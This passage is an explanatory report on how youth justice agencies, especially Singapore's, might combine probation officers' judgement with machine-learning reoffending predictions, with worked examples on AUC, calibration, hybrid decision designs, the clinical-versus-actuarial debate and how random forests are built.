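# Combining professional judgement with machine-learning predictions for young offenders

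## How young offenders are assessed and where a model can enter

Risk assessment in youth justice means estimating how likely a young offender is to reoffend and working out what help or supervision would make that less likely. Practitioners (probation officers, psychologists and social workers) have long done this by interviewing the young person and reading their case file. Researchers can now train a machine-learning model on past case files to estimate the probability of reoffending from a new one. A hybrid design uses both the practitioner's judgement and the model's estimate to reach the final assessment. Hybrid designs differ in who makes the final decision, and specialists disagree about who should.

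Childs, Frick and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Comparison of Empirically Based and Structured Professional Judgment Estimation of Risk* that overestimating risk places low-risk youths in programmes they do not need, which can leave them worse off. Underestimating risk allows crimes that the right supervision might have prevented.

### Who assesses, and what the assessment decides

In Singapore, the first assessment can come before any charge. The police, the narcotics bureau or the health regulator may refer an arrested youth for an interview known as Triage. According to *Triage and Pre-Court Diversionary Programmes*, from the Ministry of Social and Family Development (MSF), an officer from one of ten appointed social service agencies meets the youth and the parents and assesses the risk of reoffending. MSF's *What is the Triage system (Triage)?* explains that the report then goes through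 the police to the Attorney-General's Chambers, where prosecutors choose between a diversionary programme, a police warning and a charge. The programme for minor offences is six months of casework with the youth, the family and the school, and can be extended by up to six months.

If a young person pleads guilty or is found guilty in the Youth Court (formerly the Juvenile Court), the judge may call for a pre-sentence report. A probation officer usually writes it, but the statute also lets the court ask a welfare officer, a doctor or anyone else it thinks fit, as the court noted in *Public Prosecutor v XGR (a minor)*. MSF's *PCRS Annual Report 2019* describes the pre-sentence report as covering family background, attitude to the offence, risk of future offending, strengths and needs, and a rehabilitation plan. The judge discusses the case with the probation officer and two lay advisers before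 choosing an order, according to the Singapore Courts.

A probation officer's risk rating carries a lot of weight in the court's order but does not settle it, as a recent Singapore case shows. A 17-year-old had ridden a motorcycle under age and uninsured, let an unlicensed friend ride it, and displayed a forged number plate. The probation officer rated his risk of reoffending as high and recommended 18 months in a closed institution, the Singapore Boys' Home. In *Public Prosecutor v YHP*, District Judge Eugene Tay (2026) found nothing wrong with the officer's list of risk factors and cited High Court guidance that judges should be slow to depart from a probation officer's recommendation. He nevertheless ordered two weeks' detention followed by 18 months' probation, the first 12 of them in a hostel that residents leave by day for school. The youth had been attending a vocational course regularly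 since January, and a closed home would have cut it off. He has appealed against the hostel condition.

The assessment also affects how closely an officer supervises a youth on probation. According to UNAFEI, a United Nations training institute for criminal justice, Singapore has administrative, supervised and intensive grades of probation, plus a split form that combines grades, and chooses among them based on the gravity of the offence and the offender's risk. Childs and colleagues describe how Louisiana probation officers similarly use their assessments to set the supervision level, referrals to treatment and the length of probation.

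Reassessment continues until the order ends. If a youth's progress is persistently poor, the Singapore officer can take the case back to court with a progress report on whether probation should continue, according to MSF's *Probation Order*. For youths in institutions, there is also the decision whether to release them. Stoelting's *Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, a seller's description of one widely used instrument, lists release and discharge among the instrument's uses.

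### Three ways to reach a rating without a model

Ryan, an imagined sixteen-year-old, has admitted stealing from shops with two friends and punching a boy who tried to stop them. He has no earlier offences. His school attendance slipped last year, but he passed his exams. Four months ago he started a vocational course, which he attends on most days. His mother works nights.

Under unstructured judgement, the officer interviews Ryan, reads the file and reaches a view, giving each fact whatever weight seems right. The method is quick and flexible, and the officer can consider facts that no checklist covers. Chu, Goh and Chong (2015), in *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*, summarise critics' complaints that it is subjective, unreliable and poorly validated, and that nobody can reconstruct how the practitioner reached the answer. Burl (2012),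 in a doctoral dissertation, *Are File Review-Based SAVRY Ratings of Violence Risk Reliable?*, cites research in which clinicians left out risk factors specific to young people because they lacked training in them.

An actuarial tool replaces the weighing with a fixed rule. The Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), which Singapore's youth justice agencies adopted as their main instrument between 2008 and 2012, has 42 items in eight domains:

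- prior and current offences
- family circumstances and parenting
- education and employment
- peer relations
- substance abuse
- leisure and recreation
- personality and behaviour
- attitudes and orientation

The practitioner marks each item present or absent and counts the ones present, so poor use of leisure time adds as much to the total as an earlier conviction. For male youths under community supervision in Singapore, a total of 0 to 10 means low risk, 11 to 19 moderate, 20 to 26 high and 27 to 42 very high. Suppose Ryan scores 18, which is moderate risk. Two more items marked present would move him to high risk.

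The YLS/CMI relies partly on professional judgement. Practitioners can override its risk level because of circumstances specific to the case, as Chu, Ng and colleagues (2012) note in *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*. Someone also has to judge whether each item is present.

In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed list of factors but does not use a formula to combine them. The Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) has 24 risk factors (ten historical, six social or contextual, eight individual) and six protective factors. According to Burl, the manual's general rule is to rate a risk factor Low when it is absent, Moderate when it is minimally present or causes minor impairment, and High when it is prominent in the youth's history or present life and causes significant impairment. Each item also has more detailed guidance.

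The general rule also applies to item 24, low interest in or commitment to school or work. Ryan skipped classes last year, so the factor is not absent. He passed his exams and is now on a course, so the impairment was minor, and the officer scores the item Moderate. If Ryan had played truant for a year and lost his school place, the right score would be High, even with the new course, because the rule covers history as well as the present. The officer also marks the matching protective factor, strong commitment to school or work, as either Present or Absent. Four months of fair attendance is probably not yet strong commitment, so she marks it Absent.

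She can also mark any item as critical if it matters especially in this case, as Ryan's friends might. Then she gives an overall rating of Low, Moderate or High. The manual advises against adding up the items to reach this rating, but researchers often do add them up, scoring Low as 0, Moderate as 1 and High as 2, because a total is easier to analyse. Some published results on the SAVRY are therefore about a total that practitioners shouldn't use.

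Using the SAVRY properly takes some training and some time with the family. *Use of Structured Professional Judgment by Probation Officers to Assess Risk* (Lawing, Childs and colleagues, 2017) describes how probation officers in three jurisdictions of a southern US state took a two-day workshop and worked through practice cases before using it. They rated the items after interviewing the youth and a parent. The SAVRY's overall rating concerns violence, but some Louisiana officers in a study by Childs and colleagues wanted a separate rating for non-violent delinquency, so the project added one. Officers rated 34% of the 177 young people in that study low for violence and 45% low for non-violent offending. Ryan's officer rates him Moderate on both.

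### What a machine-learning model does differently

To build a machine-learning model, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case, the model returns a probability, such as 45%, whereas the YLS/CMI returns a count and a band. The model can learn to weight items differently and can also pick up combinations, such as truancy mattering more for a boy whose friends offend. A random forest, which one team has tried on young offenders in Singapore, picks up such combinations by averaging the results of many decision trees, each of which splits the cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

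Like the older actuarial tools, the model bases its output on how young people with similar records turned out. It can predict only the kind of outcome recorded in its training data. The largest of the Singapore studies here, *The Utility of the YLS/CMI-SV for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2014), counted new offences and breaches of court orders together as general recidivism. A model trained on that outcome would estimate the chance of a recorded offence or breach, not the chance of committing a crime. Closer supervision could raise that chance simply by bringing more breaches to light.

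A model that uses only the file lacks whatever the practitioner learned in person. Burl gave trained raters 35 archived files from a Philadelphia forensic clinic, without interviews, and compared their SAVRY ratings with those from the clinic's full evaluations. The file-only raters could not give an overall rating in 43% of cases and could not score 53% of the individual items. They could not score exposure to violence in the home in 86% of cases, while the clinic's evaluators had scored it in every case. The study is small, and Burl concedes that earlier file-only research reported far less missing information, so the size of the gap probably depends on how complete an agency's files are. A developer should measure that gap before assuming that the file contains the same facts the practitioner has.

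### Reading a score: AUC, base rate, false positives and calibration

Most studies of risk tools report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender received a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By the convention that Chu and colleagues cite in their YLS/CMI study, values above 0.54, 0.63 and 0.71 count as small, moderate and large effects.

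The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends within the follow-up period. Among the 3,264 young people on community supervision in that study, it was 37.6% over an average of about 4.8 years, and 10.3% for violent offences alone. The rate can be quite different for other groups and shorter periods. Fewer than 10% of Singapore youths who completed rehabilitation programmes between 2019 and 2021 reoffended within two years, according to The New Paper's *Shop theft, cheating and sexual offences top crimes by youth in 2023*.

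To see what an AUC means for actual people, take 1,000 young people of whom 360 will reoffend, and a model with an AUC of 0.70. Suppose that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve in each group, with equal spread, and that the average reoffender scores d standard deviations above the average non-reoffender. The difference between two randomly drawn scores, one from each group, then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

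AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Setting this to 0.70 gives d ≈ 0.74. Put the cut-off midway between the two averages, 0.37 standard deviations from each. Since Φ(0.37) is about 0.645, the cut-off catches 64.5% of the reoffenders and wrongly flags the remaining 35.5% of the non-reoffenders.

| | Reoffends | Does not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
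| Flagged | 232 | 227 | 459 |
| Not flagged | 128 | 413 | 541 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the cut-off flags, which is 227 of 640, or about 35%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged youths who do not reoffend, which is 227 of 459, or about 49%. So the flag is right about half the time, even though the model's AUC is just short of "large". The model classifies 645 of the 1,000 youths correctly, compared with 640 for a rule that flagged nobody.

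That comparison slightly understates the model's usefulness, because a rule that flags nobody doesn't help an officer decide whom to supervise closely. Of the youths the model flags, 51% reoffend, compared with 24% of the others. How useful that difference is depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off until only one in ten non-reoffenders is flagged reduces the false alarms to 64, but the model then identifies only 106 of the 360 reoffenders.

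The base rate matters just as much. If the AUC and the original cut-off stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 will reoffend, the model flags 64 of them along with 320 non-reoffenders, so five flags in six are wrong. Because the AUC does not change with the base rate, researchers like it for comparing tools across samples, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how often a flag is right in any particular agency.

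Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. A model is well calibrated if, among all the young people to whom it assigns a 40% risk, about 40 in 100 reoffend. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on ranking. Halving every score would make the probabilities wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is most likely to fail when an agency moves a model from one group to another. A model trained on probationers with a reoffending rate near 38% would badly overstate the risk for youths whose rate is 10%, even if it ranked them well. Calibration is arguably the property that matters most to an officer who reads "45%" beside a boy's name.

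In the worked example, a score at the cut-off is midway between the two groups' averages. It is equally typical of both groups, so a calibrated model would predict the base rate, a 36% chance of reoffending. The probability is about 54% one standard deviation above the cut-off and about 21% one standard deviation below it. Roughly 650 of the 1,000 young people have probabilities between those two figures.

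### Why adolescents are hard to predict

Offence history was the strongest predictor of general reoffending in a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 15,265 juveniles that Burl cites, but most young offenders in Singapore have little or none. Only 63 of the 3,264 probationers in the study by Chu and colleagues, fewer than 2%, had offended before the case that brought them to court. Youths whom courts and probation services refer to psychologists have longer records, but they are a selected and more troubled group. In the SAVRY study by Chu and colleagues, a fifth of the 163 referred youths had earlier offences.

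Prediction has to rely on other items, and several of them hardly vary. Raters in the large probation study marked "some criminal friends" as present for 91% of the young people and poor use of leisure time for 89%. An item that is true of nearly everyone does little to separate those who will reoffend from those who won't, however it is weighted.

Adolescents also develop quickly, so a single assessment describes a young person at only one point in that development. Chu and colleagues observe, in their study of youths who had sexually offended, that risk can fluctuate within a short period. The factors that predict violence also change with age. In the longitudinal research that Burl reviews, an early offence and substance use were the best predictors for children aged 6 to 11, while for those aged 12 to 14 social relationships ranked first and substance use fifth.

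Courts and practitioners also deliberately try to change the circumstances around young offenders. The youth in the motorcycle case had five years of irregular attendance at secondary school and then about six months of good attendance at a vocational college. A prediction over several years depends on questions such as whether he had really changed or was only behaving well before sentencing, and no one can tell that from the file. The sentence also affects the chance of reoffending. All 3,264 young people in the sample were under supervision, so the 37.6% reoffending rate already includes the effects of probation's help and restraint, and no one observed what the same young people would have done without it.

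### Five hybrid designs

Ryan's officer rates him Moderate and would recommend supervised probation. In this example, a model gives him a 45% chance of reoffending, and his (imagined) agency recommends intensive probation for anyone at 36% or above. The comparison that follows keeps these numbers fixed and varies only how the model is used in the decision.

The agency could use the practitioner's ratings as model inputs. The officer interviews Ryan and scores the items, the model combines them into the 45%, and Ryan gets intensive probation. Her skill affects each rating, but she has no say in how the model combines them. This design adds information the file leaves out, but any inconsistency between raters carries into the prediction. When Chu and colleagues had different people score the same 31 files for the large probation study, agreement on the YLS/CMI total was 0.63 on a scale where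 1 is perfect, and 0.51 for its eight-item screening version. An officer who knows which items affect the score could also change it deliberately, by rating Ryan's attendance Low where the rule makes it Moderate.

When the score is shown as advice, the officer makes her own assessment and sees the 45% beside it. She may revise her view or ignore the figure, and she doesn't have to explain either choice. Ryan most likely gets supervised probation, unless the figure changes her mind. The order matters because an officer who sees the score before writing down her rating may only be reacting to it instead of forming her own view.

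Under a right of override, the model's result stands unless the officer changes it and records why, so Ryan goes to intensive probation by default. To change that, the officer might cite his vocational course, which started too recently to show in the data. The YLS/CMI already works this way, with a simple count instead of a learned score, so there is a body of evidence on whether overrides make assessments better or worse. The officer can reach the same result as when the model only gives advice, but a busy officer with forty files may leave the default in place.

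A statistical average combines the officer's rating with the model's score, so neither decides the outcome alone. Suppose 30% of the youths whom officers previously rated Moderate went on to reoffend. The agency converts the officer's Moderate rating of Ryan into that 30%, averages it with the model's 45%, and gets 37.5%, just enough for intensive probation. If the officer's rating had twice the weight of the model's score, the result would be 35%, and Ryan would fall below the threshold. By choosing the weights, the agency therefore decides which source has more influence, although past cases can inform the choice. An average helps most when the two sources make different mistakes. If both rely on Ryan's attendance record, averaging counts the same evidence twice.

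Finally, the model can sort cases so that officers concentrate on the uncertain ones. Young people with very low or very high scores follow a standard route, and officers interview those in between. If the middle range is 21% to 54%, Ryan falls within it, so he gets a full assessment and the officer makes the decision. Singapore researchers have considered a similar but simpler approach, in which everyone is screened with the eight-item version of the YLS/CMI and only those at moderate or high risk are assessed on the full 42 items.

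How much work sorting would save depends on the model's accuracy, and the results are discouraging in the worked example, where the AUC is 0.70. About 650 of the 1,000 young people fall in the middle band and still need an officer's full attention. About 200 fall below it, of whom about 31 will reoffend. The other 150 fall above it and would get the most intensive supervision with the least human scrutiny, although about 55 of them would not have reoffended. An agency could save more time by narrowing the band, but the model would then make more errors that no practitioner reviews.

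## Three views on whether the practitioner or the model should lead

Ryan would not receive the same order under all five designs, and specialists disagree about which one an agency should adopt. One group would base the decision on the score and have officers override it only rarely. Another would leave the decision with the officer and treat the score as one input. A third group objects to predicting whether an individual child will offend, or would accept such predictions only for allocating support.

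### The case for letting the score lead

The argument began with adult prisoners. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. For each person, he took 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizable share of cases undecided. By 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons for his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians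 in all of them.

Meehl compared two ways of combining facts. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, and the rule can be anything from a simple count like the YLS/CMI to a machine-learning model. A practitioner may still supply the facts. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a medical study in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula applied to the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. Someone who wants the score to lead can therefore still want Ryan's officer to interview him and rate the items, as long as a fixed rule combines her ratings.

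Dawes and colleagues explain the formula's advantage by splitting a person's judgements into three parts. The first is what a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce. The second is random, because the same officer may rate the same file differently on another day. The third is stable but follows no weighted sum, and might be called intuition. In the research they review, only the weighted sum correlates with what later happens, so the other two parts make the person's predictions less accurate. For example, if the weighted sum accounts for 60% of the variation in an officer's ratings and would by itself correlate 0.30 with reoffending, her actual ratings correlate only 0.30 × √0.6, or about 0.23, so a formula that copied her usual weights would predict reoffending better than she does.

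Training on past cases can also correct the weights, whereas practitioners seldom learn systematically what happened to the people they assessed. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to predict reoffending from short case descriptions. Algorithms did about as well as people in one dataset and better in three others, and the gap was especially large when participants were not told immediately whether each answer was right. Trained officers might do better than the public, but they too mostly work without immediate feedback.

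A study of adult parole in Pennsylvania is closer to probation work. Interviewers rated prisoners' prospects on supervision and their risk of further crime, and researchers followed those released for a year, during which about a quarter failed. Dawes and colleagues report that no interviewer rating correlated above 0.06 with any outcome, while a model with three variables (offence type, convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 25% base rate and bell-shaped scores, those correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.54 and 0.64, so the model was weak and the interviewers were close to guessing.

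The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and refused parole to about 15% of the prisoners, so nobody could observe how the people the interviewers thought most dangerous would have behaved. Dawes and colleagues reply, correctly, that critics only suppose that such effects would vindicate the clinician and never produce data. But nobody could collect that data here, because the prisoners who were refused parole stayed in prison.

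### What the meta-analyses found

William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, that pitted human judgement against a mechanical rule in predicting health or behaviour. To put them on one scale, they transformed each accuracy figure. For hit rates, the difference is

arcsin √(rule's hit rate) − arcsin √(clinician's hit rate),

which comes to about 0.1 when the rule is right 60% of the time and the clinician 50%. They took the median difference within each study and counted anything beyond 0.1 as a clear win. In the summary that Grove and Meehl give, the rule won 64 studies, the clinician won eight, and 64 were roughly level. The full report, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

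Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners and found a similar result. They drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the 48 that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners, though the advantage varied with what was being predicted, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

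These results are harder to dismiss because the clinicians in most of Grove's studies had all the facts that the rule used and more, so any bias ran in their favour. Experience and professional training also made little difference to how clinicians compared with the rule. Even *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) describes more than 50 years of research as one-sided in favour of formal rules.

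It is less clear how much of this applies to youth probation. In nearly half of the studies, the rule and the human did about equally well, and Grove and Meehl count those in the rule's favour because a rule is usually cheaper. A rule would save less in youth probation, where an officer has to see the family anyway to write a rehabilitation plan. The studies also covered subjects as varied as bankruptcies and job training, and the human judgement in them was mostly informal, whereas an officer who has just rated 24 SAVRY items is judging in a more disciplined way.

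The meta-analyses also give little support to machine learning over simpler formulas. Dawes and colleagues stress that a weighted sum predicts almost as well with the wrong weights as with the best ones, provided each item counts in the right direction. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted counts did somewhat worse than fitted weights. But once they excluded one unusually large study, formulas that included combinations of factors (the kind of pattern a random forest can detect) were only about two percentage points better than formulas that did not. A reader who accepts Meehl's argument therefore has good reason to prefer a fixed rule to an officer's impression, but much less reason to replace the YLS/CMI's count with a learned model.

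### Why its supporters would rarely let an officer change the score

Many practitioners say they use both methods. Grove and Meehl call this a false compromise. If the score indicates intensive probation and the officer recommends supervised probation, Ryan can receive only one, so somebody has to decide which method to follow. Grove and Meehl's argument is sound against a vague promise to consider everything, but it doesn't apply to the statistical average, which is itself a mechanical rule that includes the officer's overall rating.

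People have also done worse than a formula when they were shown its result and invited to improve on it. In one experiment, participants picked baseball's most valuable player from past seasons. The researchers told them that a simple rule, choosing the candidate whose team finished higher, was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and neither group did as well as the rule alone. An earlier experiment with psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried this in only a few settings. They advise people to "use their heads to improve their models". On this view, if Ryan's officer believes that a new vocational course protects boys like him, she should ask the developer to add it as an item and test whether it does.

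Corrections officials have taken up the argument for actuarial tools. The New Zealand Department of Corrections applied it to young offenders, citing a review by the psychologist James Bonta which found that most offender assessment before the 1980s relied on unvalidated clinical judgement. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, which covers adults on US federal supervision, Thomas Cohen and colleagues treat it as settled that actuarial tools are superior and argue that officers' overrides make prediction worse. BOCSAR's *Predictive validity of risk needs assessment for young offenders under community supervision* (2017) sets out a milder version for New South Wales, which would use administrative records to screen everyone and keep the full assessment of needs for a smaller group.

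### The case for letting the practitioner lead

The best-known reason for overruling a formula comes from Meehl himself. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the cases used to build it. Ryan's equivalent might be that the two friends he stole with have moved abroad.

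The fact can be far less decisive for Ryan than for the professor. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which here is how common the fact is among those who reoffend divided by how common it is among those who don't. Lowering the professor's probability from 90% to below 50% takes a ratio under 1/9. Ryan's 45% only has to fall below his agency's threshold of 36%, which takes a ratio of about 0.69. If half of the non-reoffenders with Ryan's score had started a course like his, the course would be enough to bring him below the threshold as long as no more than about a third of the reoffenders had started one. More ordinary facts can therefore justify departing from the model when its prediction is less certain. Unfortunately, an officer who slightly misjudges such a fact will also move boys across the threshold for no good reason, and Meehl's followers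 expect that to happen often.

Research in intensive care has tested whether seeing the person improves predictions. Dawes and colleagues describe a hospital study in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II did. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed that kind of judgement. The specialist probably did better than the older system because he or she knew facts that it lacked. Where an agency's files are as thin as those Burl studied, practitioners who have met the young person probably still have this advantage over a model.

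Some psychologists go further and doubt that an officer can learn much about one person from a group's reoffending rate. Stephen Hart, who helped develop structured professional judgement for adults, argued this with Christine Michie and David Cooke in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007). They took a standard formula for the margin of error around a group's rate and applied it to a group of one. For Ryan's 45%, it gives a range of about 4% to 93%, which looks useless. But the same formula gives about 5% to 95% for a coin known to be fair, so the width comes from setting the group size to one and isn't evidence of how good the model is. Grove and Meehl argue that group rates still matter for a single decision, because a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once would choose the revolver with one bullet over the revolver with five.

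A stronger argument is that officers have to plan help as well as predict. A score of 45% doesn't tell Ryan's officer whether to work on his friendships, his evenings alone or his attendance. Grove and Meehl respond that choosing any intervention already involves a prediction, namely that it will improve the person's chances. They are right, but it is a different prediction from the one that a risk model makes. The officer needs to know

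P(reoffends | supervised probation) − P(reoffends | intensive probation)

for Ryan, and his score contains neither term. It is an average over whatever supervision similar youths happened to receive. If intensive probation would lower one boy's risk from 45% to 44% and another's from 30% to 20%, the boy with the lower score should get the place.

Some evidence, though from adults, suggests that officers' judgement can add to a risk score. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could depart from the supervision level that a score recommended. Parolees near the score thresholds were assigned to officers at random, so the researchers could compare the results of stricter and more lenient officers. When officers raised the level, reoffending fell. The officers may have been picking out people who would benefit from closer supervision, or closer supervision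 may simply help most people near a threshold. Either way, their changes had a benefit that a measure of predictive accuracy would miss.

Planning also depends on a youth's strengths, and older records list few of them. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *The Utility of SAPROF-YV Ratings for Predicting Recidivism in Male Youth*, tested an instrument for rating protective factors among youths under community supervision in Singapore, where assessment had until recently concentrated on deficits. A model trained on files from that period would have a good deal of information about Ryan's truancy and little about an aunt he trusts. For the pre-sentence report that MSF describes, the officer has to consider more than this, including whether the youth can keep to the requirements of probation.

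The Singapore team that trained a random forest on young offenders' records also wanted it to augment professional judgement, for practical reasons. Probation officers already make recommendations from their experience and an actuarial tool, but they struggle to make full use of the large amount of data their agency collects. A model can search those data and direct officers' attention to the youths most likely to reoffend. In this view, the officer still makes the recommendation, and the score helps her decide where to put her effort. The team's main evidence was that the model predicted better than conventional statistical methods, which does not show that officers make better recommendations when they see its score.

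McClory Tiarks and colleagues (2026), writing about probation generally, find AI attractive mainly because it could take over some of practitioners' tasks, giving officers more time to build relationships with the people they supervise. They also warn of ethical and legal risks, including bias. If AI's main role is to free up officers' time, a tool that transcribes interviews might be more useful to them than one that predicts reoffending.

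Finally, a court and a child can question a practitioner. The judge in the motorcycle case had the officer's list of risk factors in front of him when he departed from the recommendation. A boy who disputes a claim about his truancy can give his side to the person who wrote it. With a random forest, even the developer may struggle to say which facts produced the 45%. But an officer's stated reasons are not always her real ones, as critics of unstructured judgement have long complained. A count like the YLS/CMI is arguably easier to scrutinise than either an officer's judgement or a random forest, since anyone can check the items and add them up.

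### The case against scoring individual children

Child First is an approach to youth justice that treats a young person in trouble as a child before an offender. The criminologists Kevin Haines and Stephen Case set out its main ideas in *Positive Youth Justice* (2015), and the Youth Justice Board for England and Wales adopted it as a guiding principle. The Board's version has four parts: seeing children as children, helping them build a positive identity, involving them in decisions, and diverting them from the stigma of the justice system.

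Haines and Case developed it in opposition to a system that relied heavily on scores. From 2000, youth offending teams in England and Wales used a form called Asset, on which practitioners rated twelve areas of a child's life from 0 to 4 by how strongly each was linked to further offending. From 2009, under a policy called the Scaled Approach, teams used the total to guide how intensively they supervised the child. In *Understanding Youth Offending* (2009), Case and Haines objected that this turned a child's experiences into numbers, treated correlations as causes and left out the child's own account. A child living in poverty could also receive more supervision than a better-off child who had committed the same offence. All of these objections would still apply if machine learning combined the numbers.

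One of their concerns is labelling. Adults who see "high risk" on a file may treat a boy as an offender, and he may come to see himself as one. The sociologists Lesley McAra and Susan McVie, who followed about 4,300 young people in Edinburgh, found in 2007 that those drawn furthest into the youth justice system were less likely to stop offending than similar youths who were not. They matched the groups only on recorded characteristics, so an unrecorded difference could still explain the result. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials in 2010 and concluded that formally processing juveniles did not reduce their later offending and on the whole seemed to increase it.

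These studies measured contact with the system and did not test the effect of a score. A high score would do this kind of harm if it led to more contact. A low score could spare a child that harm if an agency used the model only to divert more children. The evidence is therefore a reason to worry about designs that would put Ryan on intensive probation because of his 45%, but a weaker reason to worry about prediction itself.

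Prediction may also widen the system's reach, which criminologists call net-widening. Once an agency can estimate risk, it can apply the estimate to children who have not offended. England did something similar in the 2000s, when Youth Inclusion and Support Panels took referrals of children aged 8 to 13 whom local agencies considered at risk of offending. As the system's reach widens, a larger share of flags are wrong because the base rate falls. In the earlier worked example, five flags in six were wrong at a base rate of 10%, and the base rate among children with no offences would usually be lower.

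Critics also say that a score treats a changing person as fixed. Practitioners can reassess the young person, and Dawes and colleagues answer the charge that formulas are rigid by pointing out that developers can retrain them. But retraining has to wait for outcomes, so a model that predicts reoffending over five years can learn only from young people whom officers assessed at least five years ago, when schools, drugs and policing may all have been different. A one-year outcome would shorten the delay but miss later offences.

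Some critics would use the data for a different purpose. *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, is about criminal justice in general. It argues that researchers should use machine learning to study what drives crime and which interventions work, instead of forecasting who will offend. For Ryan, that could mean an offer of evening activities while his mother is at work, with no risk level on his file. Supporters of practitioner-led assessment make a similar argument about planning. Both approaches would need models of what helps, which are harder to build than models of who reoffends.

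Child First has its own difficulty in serious cases, because a court choosing between probation and custody will form some view of the risk even without a numerical score. Supporters of Child First can answer that the seriousness of the offence should limit the sentence and the child's needs should determine the help offered. That would settle most cases like Ryan's, where the offences are minor. It is less convincing for a boy who has badly hurt someone, because a judge can hardly ignore the chance that he will do it again.

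### Five questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, since even a perfectly accurate model would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to punish children for what they might do. But much of it depends on five questions that research can answer.

1. How well do models predict young people's reoffending, and do they beat practitioners and simple counts? Without a clear advantage, there is little reason to let a machine-learning score lead.
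2. Does combining the practitioner's judgement with the model predict better than the model alone? If the officer's rating adds nothing, the case for keeping it has to rest on planning and accountability.
3. When practitioners override a score, do they mostly find real broken legs, or do they make the assessment less accurate?
4. How do practitioners respond to a score? An officer who nearly always follows it is leading in name only, and if she ignores it, the agency has paid for a model that changes nothing.
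5. Which young people bear the errors? The objections to labelling and net-widening have more force if the wrongly flagged children come mainly from poor families or from minorities whom the police already watch closely.

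## How well models predict young people's reoffending

In 2017, in the study closest to Ryan's case, the Singapore team trained its random forest on records from the country's probation service. Researchers have since tried machine-learning models on young people in Japan, England and China. The larger studies suggest that a model predicts somewhat better than a simple count. Some teams report much higher figures, but these have other explanations.

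### A random forest for Singapore's probation service

The team had data on 3,744 young people who had come to the probation service for rehabilitation. The inputs were the separate items of the officers' risk assessment tool and administrative data such as education and type of dwelling, all of which the service already collected. Earlier models had used totals instead of separate items. Two boys with 18 points each have identical totals, even if one boy's points come mostly from school and family and the other's from friends and drugs.

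The team trained the forest on 60% of the cases (about 2,250) and tested it on the other 40% (about 1,500). A forest can fit its training cases almost perfectly, so only its accuracy on unseen cases is a useful measure of how well it predicts. The standard procedure for growing a forest has five steps.

1. The program draws about 2,250 cases at random from the 2,250 training cases, putting each one back after drawing it. Some young people turn up two or three times, and about 37% don't turn up at all.
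2. It picks a handful of inputs at random and tries the possible ways of dividing the cases in two on each of them. It keeps the division that best separates reoffenders from the rest.
3. It repeats the second step inside each new group, with a fresh handful of inputs each time, until the groups are very small or no longer mixed. The result is one decision tree.
4. It starts again with a new random draw and grows another tree, usually several hundred times.
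5. A new case then goes down every tree. If 225 of 500 trees place Ryan among the reoffenders, his score is 45%.

Programs commonly compare divisions in the second step using the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of reoffenders in a group. It is 0.5 when half the group reoffends and 0 when everyone or no one does. Suppose 40 of 100 boys reoffend. The impurity is then 0.48. Dividing the boys by truancy gives 50 truants, of whom 28 reoffend, and 50 others, of whom 12 do. The two groups have impurities of 0.49 and 0.36, an average of 0.43, so the division lowers the impurity by 0.05. The program divides the boys by truancy only if no other input in the handful lowers the impurity more.

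A single tree is unreliable, because a few different cases in the training data can change its first division and everything below it. Averaging reduces this instability. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

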